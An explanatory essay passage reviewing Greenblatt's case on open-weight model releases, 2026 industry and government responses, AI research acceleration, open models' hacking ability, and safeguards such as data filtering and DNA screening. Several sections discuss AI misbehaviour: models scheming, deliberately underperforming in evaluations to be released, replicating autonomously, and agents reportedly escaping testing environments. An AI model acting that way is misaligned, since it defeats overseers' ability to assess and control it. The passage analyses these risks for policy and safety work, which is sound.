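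One reader called the model "benchmaxxed", meaning that its developers had optimised it for benchmarks at the expense of real ability. The reader said that it scored below o4-mini, and sometimes below much smaller open models, on less familiar tests run by outsiders, and that it made things up so often that it posed next to no risk. Greenblatt found this plausible and said he had only looked at the benchmark results. If the reader was right, releasing the model carried less risk but also less benefit, because the model was less useful for studying near-frontier AI. Another reader, who had laboratory experience, doubted that written tests could settle the question, and the later trial with novices partly supports that doubt.

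### What he would have people campaign for

Greenblatt tentatively supported the release of gpt-oss-120b, but he doesn't campaign for open weights. He describes releasing models over the amateur-uplift threshold as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thinks safety advocates have better uses for their time than promoting such releases. He also thinks people who worry most about takeover shouldn't campaign against these releases, which probably help reduce that risk. Open weights are popular with several important groups, so opposing them would use up political influence.

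He has some sympathy for people who simply say that they find a release unacceptably dangerous, and he doesn't count that as campaigning. But he doesn't want people to push companies that are still writing their safety policies to promise not to release models over this threshold. He also doesn't want them to demand that existing limits apply earlier, or to attack a release as very harmful overall because it helped amateurs make weapons.

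He would rather they criticised companies for breaking their own policies, weakening them without serious justification or testing their models badly. He also wants pressure on companies to put safeguards on closed models, filter virology out of training data and support better screening of DNA orders.

Greenblatt thinks companies that promised to withhold dangerous models should face pressure to keep that promise, but others shouldn't face pressure to make it. This could teach companies to promise less. But his reason for wanting promises kept applies even to unwise promises. He thinks a public record of companies breaking their policies would help the world decide how much regulation it needs. He would also accept a company substantially weakening its policy if it made a clear public case that was honest about the downsides, though he doubts any company would do this.

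A company can be wrong to decide alone to release a model, even if the release does more good than harm. Greenblatt calls publishing a model with a reasonable chance of being over the threshold "unilateral and aggressive", unless an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision, such as a reasonably informed and representative citizens' assembly.

Greenblatt isn't persuaded by people who argue for opposing open releases early, before they do much harm, to set a precedent for later and more dangerous models, because campaigners would be starting a big fight over a demand they only half believed in, and the precedent might not be worth much if they won. He is also unsure whether campaigning against open weights is ever productive. One reader tentatively agreed but thought it valuable for some people to say in advance that release was a terrible idea, so that others would trust them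 after something went wrong.

### The industry letter of July 2026

A year later, the fight Greenblatt wanted to avoid broke out anyway, although safety advocates didn't start it. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, Microsoft and other companies published a letter supporting open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that open models let many people find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Greenblatt makes a similar point about research, but he expects openness to lead to deaths and supports it only up to a certain level of capability.

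Mowshowitz thought the letter was mostly commercially motivated. Companies that sell chips or cloud computing benefit from cheap models, and they had nothing to lose by signing. He also thought the signatories had borrowed an argument from open-source software, where many people can inspect the code, and that it mostly doesn't apply to weights. In *AI #179 Part 2* he says that frontier models with open weights are unsafe and nothing can fix this, because users can easily remove any restriction. He accepts that someone might think release is worth the danger. But he expects governments to respond to dangerous open models by watching and controlling people much more closely, a harm Greenblatt doesn't include. Mowshowitz therefore thinks keeping a few models closed would leave everyone freer.

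Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about AI takeover, reached almost the same practical advice as Greenblatt in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He is neutral on open weights and doubts they can last, but he wouldn't use political capital to ban them. He argues that governments much prefer reacting to disasters to preparing for them, so campaigners should demand early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks takeover meets that test, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, but that hacking doesn't. Bioterrorism scares him more than hacking, but he expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and he thinks a government would panic after the first few deaths. Until then, he thinks people should only state their honest prediction.

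This works less well for pandemics than for hacking. Alexander admits that bioterrorists are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempted attack while AI helps only a little. If Greenblatt is right that most of the expected deaths come from a few enormous events, the first AI-assisted attack that anyone notices could be one of them. A ban then would stop new releases but couldn't recall models people had already downloaded. Greenblatt's own argument doesn't depend on a warning, because he thinks release at this level is probably good on balance even if none comes.

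Three days after the letter appeared, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered it in a statement for the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He also argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't keep terrorists from using them. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released, and thought the testing requirement would have to include China to be effective.

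Amodei rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that attackers would have the advantage in biology, because they might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years. Tests by the nonprofit SaferAI provide some evidence against the claim about safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received in those tests.

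Mandatory testing could address Greenblatt's objection that companies make these decisions alone, if an independent body ran the tests and could block a release. But tests like the ones Amodei wants would measure only a model's dangers, not its value to safety research. A regulator who accepted Greenblatt's reasoning might find that a model could help amateurs make weapons and still let the company publish it.

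## What would change the verdict, and has it happened?

Greenblatt defends release only for models just over the amateur-uplift threshold. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* also names higher capability levels at which he expects open weights to do net harm. One is the ability to significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster. Algorithmic progress means getting more ability from the same computing power. Another is autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. He is less certain about AI that speeds up research on biological weapons. He also opposes releases that reveal important training methods other leading developers don't already know.

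He says little about why faster AI research or ARA would reverse his view, but the reason seems to be his main worry, AI takeover. A model that speeds up AI research could bring very capable systems sooner and leave less time to make them safe, and a model that can survive on its own is already hard to control. By his figures, the benefit he needs is so small that a slight increase in takeover risk from either source would cancel it.

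### Faster AI research

In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt thought even the best closed models were well short of speeding up AI progress 1.5 times. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), on Redwood Research's blog, he guessed that AI tools let engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic work as if they were 1.6 times faster, but he thought they had sped up AI progress as a whole by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall speedup was smaller because engineering is only part of the work, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and some progress comes from training bigger models rather than from better methods.

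The evidence since then points higher. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The doubling is uncertain, because different ways of analysing the benchmarks give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

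These figures cover all AI progress, but Greenblatt's threshold is for algorithmic progress alone. He guessed in April that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress. If the rest continues at its old pace, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than the total. The table converts the estimates on that basis and counts only the 80% of METR's acceleration that comes from AI.

| Estimate | Overall progress | Algorithmic progress, AI's effect only |
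|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | 1.15–1.2 times faster | 1.2–1.3 times faster |
| Anthropic, lowest estimate | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, with other companies' models included | 1.4 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Anthropic, main estimate | 2 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Anthropic, highest estimate | 2.9 | 2.9–3.5 |

Anthropic's internal models have therefore probably passed Greenblatt's mark, though a defensible change in the data puts them roughly on it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a similar speed-up of two to three times for algorithms. She works at METR but not on this study, and Greenblatt helped with her modelling. She thinks Anthropic has also crossed its own threshold, which is a doubling of overall progress that is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating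 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

For AI to double overall progress, it has to make researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so speeding up algorithmic progress two to three times means speeding up labour by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling progress would take a much larger gain, about ten times what it then observed. Greenblatt disagreed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, arguing that making researchers 40 times faster would much more than double progress.

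The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) mostly measure how often agents finish the jobs people give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. This doesn't mean algorithms are improving twice as fast. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, and success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Slow experiments can also hold up a project after agents have done the rest.

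In the same report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. If that is the most they would give up, a team with agents does about as much as a team two-thirds larger without them, which is a large gain but far less than tenfold.

The effect is harder to see outside the companies. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined public records of people making AI training and other algorithms more efficient. Language models contributed to some of them, but by August none showed a clear change of pace like those in mathematics and in finding software flaws. This may be better evidence about open weights than METR's study, because it shows what people achieve without Anthropic's unreleased models, computing power and expertise. A model that doubles the pace of progress inside Anthropic might do much less for a small laboratory that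 downloads it.

Anthropic's secrecy also bears on Greenblatt's objection that open releases can leak training methods. Other developers can study an open model's architecture and may be able to infer something about its training data from its outputs. In 2025 he thought such leaks mattered little in most cases, because AI companies were already so bad at keeping secrets. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping "accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it has methods worth hiding. If it is right, a release that exposed such methods could do harm even if the model itself were fairly weak.

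### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, with that of earlier closed models. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and some longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the longer attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months.

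A gap measured in months can hide a big difference in ability when closed models improve suddenly, as they did in April 2026. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks built around real browser flaws, the best closed models gained full control in 20 on average, while Kimi K3 gained it in none.

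Both studies cover only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. The studies don't show whether an open model could help someone make a virus, because a developer might have trained its model heavily on code and hardly at all on practical biology, or the reverse.

They don't measure AI research either, so any date for an open model crossing Greenblatt's threshold is a guess. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. An open model four to seven months behind those would arrive between November 2026 and February 2027. But AISI measures that lag from public releases, and companies use their best models internally first,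 so the first half of 2027 seems more likely. It could be much later if the public record is the better guide.

The period in which Greenblatt's argument favours release may therefore be short. In May 2025 Anthropic first said it couldn't rule out that one of its models had crossed the amateur-uplift threshold. The models that METR thinks may have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research came about 14 months later. If open models reach the same two points about 14 months apart too, safety researchers would have a little over a year to get the benefit he hopes for before he would consider new releases harmful.

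### Models that survive on their own

To escape its developer, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights, but an open model's weights are already public. It would only need a way to pay for computers to run on, or computers it could break into. A person could also deliberately set one running, and its developer couldn't switch it off.

Kimi K3 has part of the ability that ARA requires. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Closed models have also escaped environments meant to contain them. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. But ARA also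 requires a model to keep finding resources and avoid removal for a long time, which neither the simulated attack nor the escapes show.

One reader of Greenblatt's essay worried that a company might release such a model by mistake. A dangerous model could deliberately do badly in its developer's tests, which the reader thought would be fairly easy given their quality. The developer would then publish the weights, and the model could start copying itself. The reader considered this the main way that open releases at 2025 capability levels might lead to human extinction.

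Greenblatt's later estimates suggest that this was unlikely in early 2026 but would become more likely. In April he put the chance that the best internal systems were coherently scheming against their developers at perhaps 0.5%, and he expected it to be several times higher by the end of the year. He thought those systems very probably weren't capable enough to do much scheming without people noticing. Open models were even less capable, which made it harder for them to hide anything.

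Developers can check for hidden ability by training a model to do as well as possible on dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Training it only to stop refusing may not be enough, because a model can comply with a request and still do the work badly on purpose.

### New biological weapons

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a higher biological threshold, CBRN-4, which Greenblatt uses as an example of the point where AI can significantly accelerate weapons research. At the amateur-uplift threshold, the danger is mainly that more people could make weapons that experts already understand. Above CBRN-4, AI could also help people design more dangerous ones. He thinks open weights would then be "more straightforwardly bad", but he is less sure of this than about AI research.

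His own figures show why he might hesitate. Suppose release at this level caused 10 million expected deaths a year, a hundred times his earlier estimate. If later AI systems would kill 20% of humanity on average, as he expects, release would break even by reducing that risk by one part in 164. That is a much larger reduction than the one part in 16,000 required under his earlier estimate, but someone who thinks open models are important for safety research could still believe they would achieve it. Faster AI research, by contrast, would increase the takeover risk itself.

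His April post deals mostly with the lower threshold. He thought the best models, without safeguards, would probably seriously help would-be terrorists who had little biological training but were very good at using AI. Nobody knew how large the effect was. He also thought most of the risk might come from moderately skilled people, such as biology doctoral students without expertise in viruses. He didn't think public models, with their safeguards, had more than doubled the risk of bioterrorism, though he was pretty unsure.

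Some of the most detailed recent testing of open models comes from the AI company Thinking Machines, which has released two, Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own tests and those of four outside organisations, one of which checked whether the models gave help with CBRN weapons and hacking. The company also trained versions that complied with harmful requests. These gave no new help with weapons and did about as well as existing open models. That is evidence that they are below CBRN-4 only if the existing models are below it, and comparing open models with each other can't show whether any of them is.

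### Would companies and governments stop?

Greenblatt guessed that large AI companies and governments probably wouldn't want to keep releasing weights at these higher levels, so campaigners mostly needn't worry about deliberate releases. He admitted that companies might underestimate a model, or have commercial reasons to release one no matter how capable it was.

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day the model had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely followed coding leaderboard. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. But nobody has shown that Kimi K3 speeds up AI research by 50%, sustains itself or helps design new weapons, so its release doesn't refute Greenblatt's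 guess.

China's government seems less committed to openness than Moonshot AI. The day after the launch, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI, but he also called for monitoring and emergency-response systems. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The most restrictive option was to bar public release.

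In October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The controls could give officials a chance to stop a release, though they aren't a ban. The ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, and competition with the United States is an obvious further motive. Greenblatt's guess looks more plausible for governments than it did in July, if officials can tell when a model has become dangerous.

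Companies' release decisions have the same weakness. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models, much as OpenAI had concluded about gpt-oss-120b. Thinking Machines accepts that this comparison isn't enough, and says its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier. Until companies use absolute limits, the gradual drift that OpenAI's researchers warned about could take open models past Greenblatt's thresholds.

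### What would make release safer?

Greenblatt wants developers to filter hazardous virology out of the training data or make the model forget it. He guesses that this would reduce the risk from open models by a factor of two or three, lowering his estimate of 100,000 deaths a year to between 33,000 and 50,000. Someone could still train the material back in, but the extra work might deter some people, and a model that learns the material late might not learn it as well.

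In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by removing documents related to dangerous biology before training their models. Thinking Machines summarises this line of work as showing that filtered models do worse on tests of harmful ability and keep their unrelated abilities. This is more encouraging than OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss-120b, where reducing biology data had no substantial effect. OpenAI compared two different models, though, so its comparison was a weaker test of filtering.

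Thinking Machines suggests that filtering might work in biology because much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out. The company also warns that a model with strong general reasoning might reconstruct what the filter removed, and that developers may not be able to cleanly separate dangerous knowledge from ordinary science. Both problems would probably get worse as models improve. Filtering also does little about faster AI research or ARA, because those depend on programming and general problem-solving, which developers want their models to have.

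Greenblatt also stresses screening by companies that make DNA to order. He wants better software to check orders and serious checks on customers. He thinks this could eliminate most of the risk at the amateur-uplift level, whichever model an attacker uses. If it removed half of the deaths left after filtering, his estimate would fall to about 17,000 to 25,000 a year. He doesn't expect screening to work as well once AI can help with research on new weapons. In mid-2025 he wrote that defences of this kind weren't in place.

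Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in stages. A developer would first give a small group access through its own servers, then open monitored access to the public, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. Before the weights were published, vetted safety researchers could study the model's internals and customers could retrain it on the developer's servers, while the developer could still watch for misuse and withdraw access. Thinking Machines sells such a retraining service, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. It hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

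Staging would give people time to prepare. A few months may be enough to patch important software, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine. Staging would also weaken Greenblatt's case for the final step, since safety researchers would already have much of the access he wants from open weights.

If misalignment were solved, so that people could reliably make AI systems do what they intended, Greenblatt might support open weights even for highly capable models. He would no longer have much reason to fear faster AI research or a model running on its own. He would still worry about models that could carry out biological research entirely by themselves, because a perfectly obedient model would also follow a terrorist's instructions.
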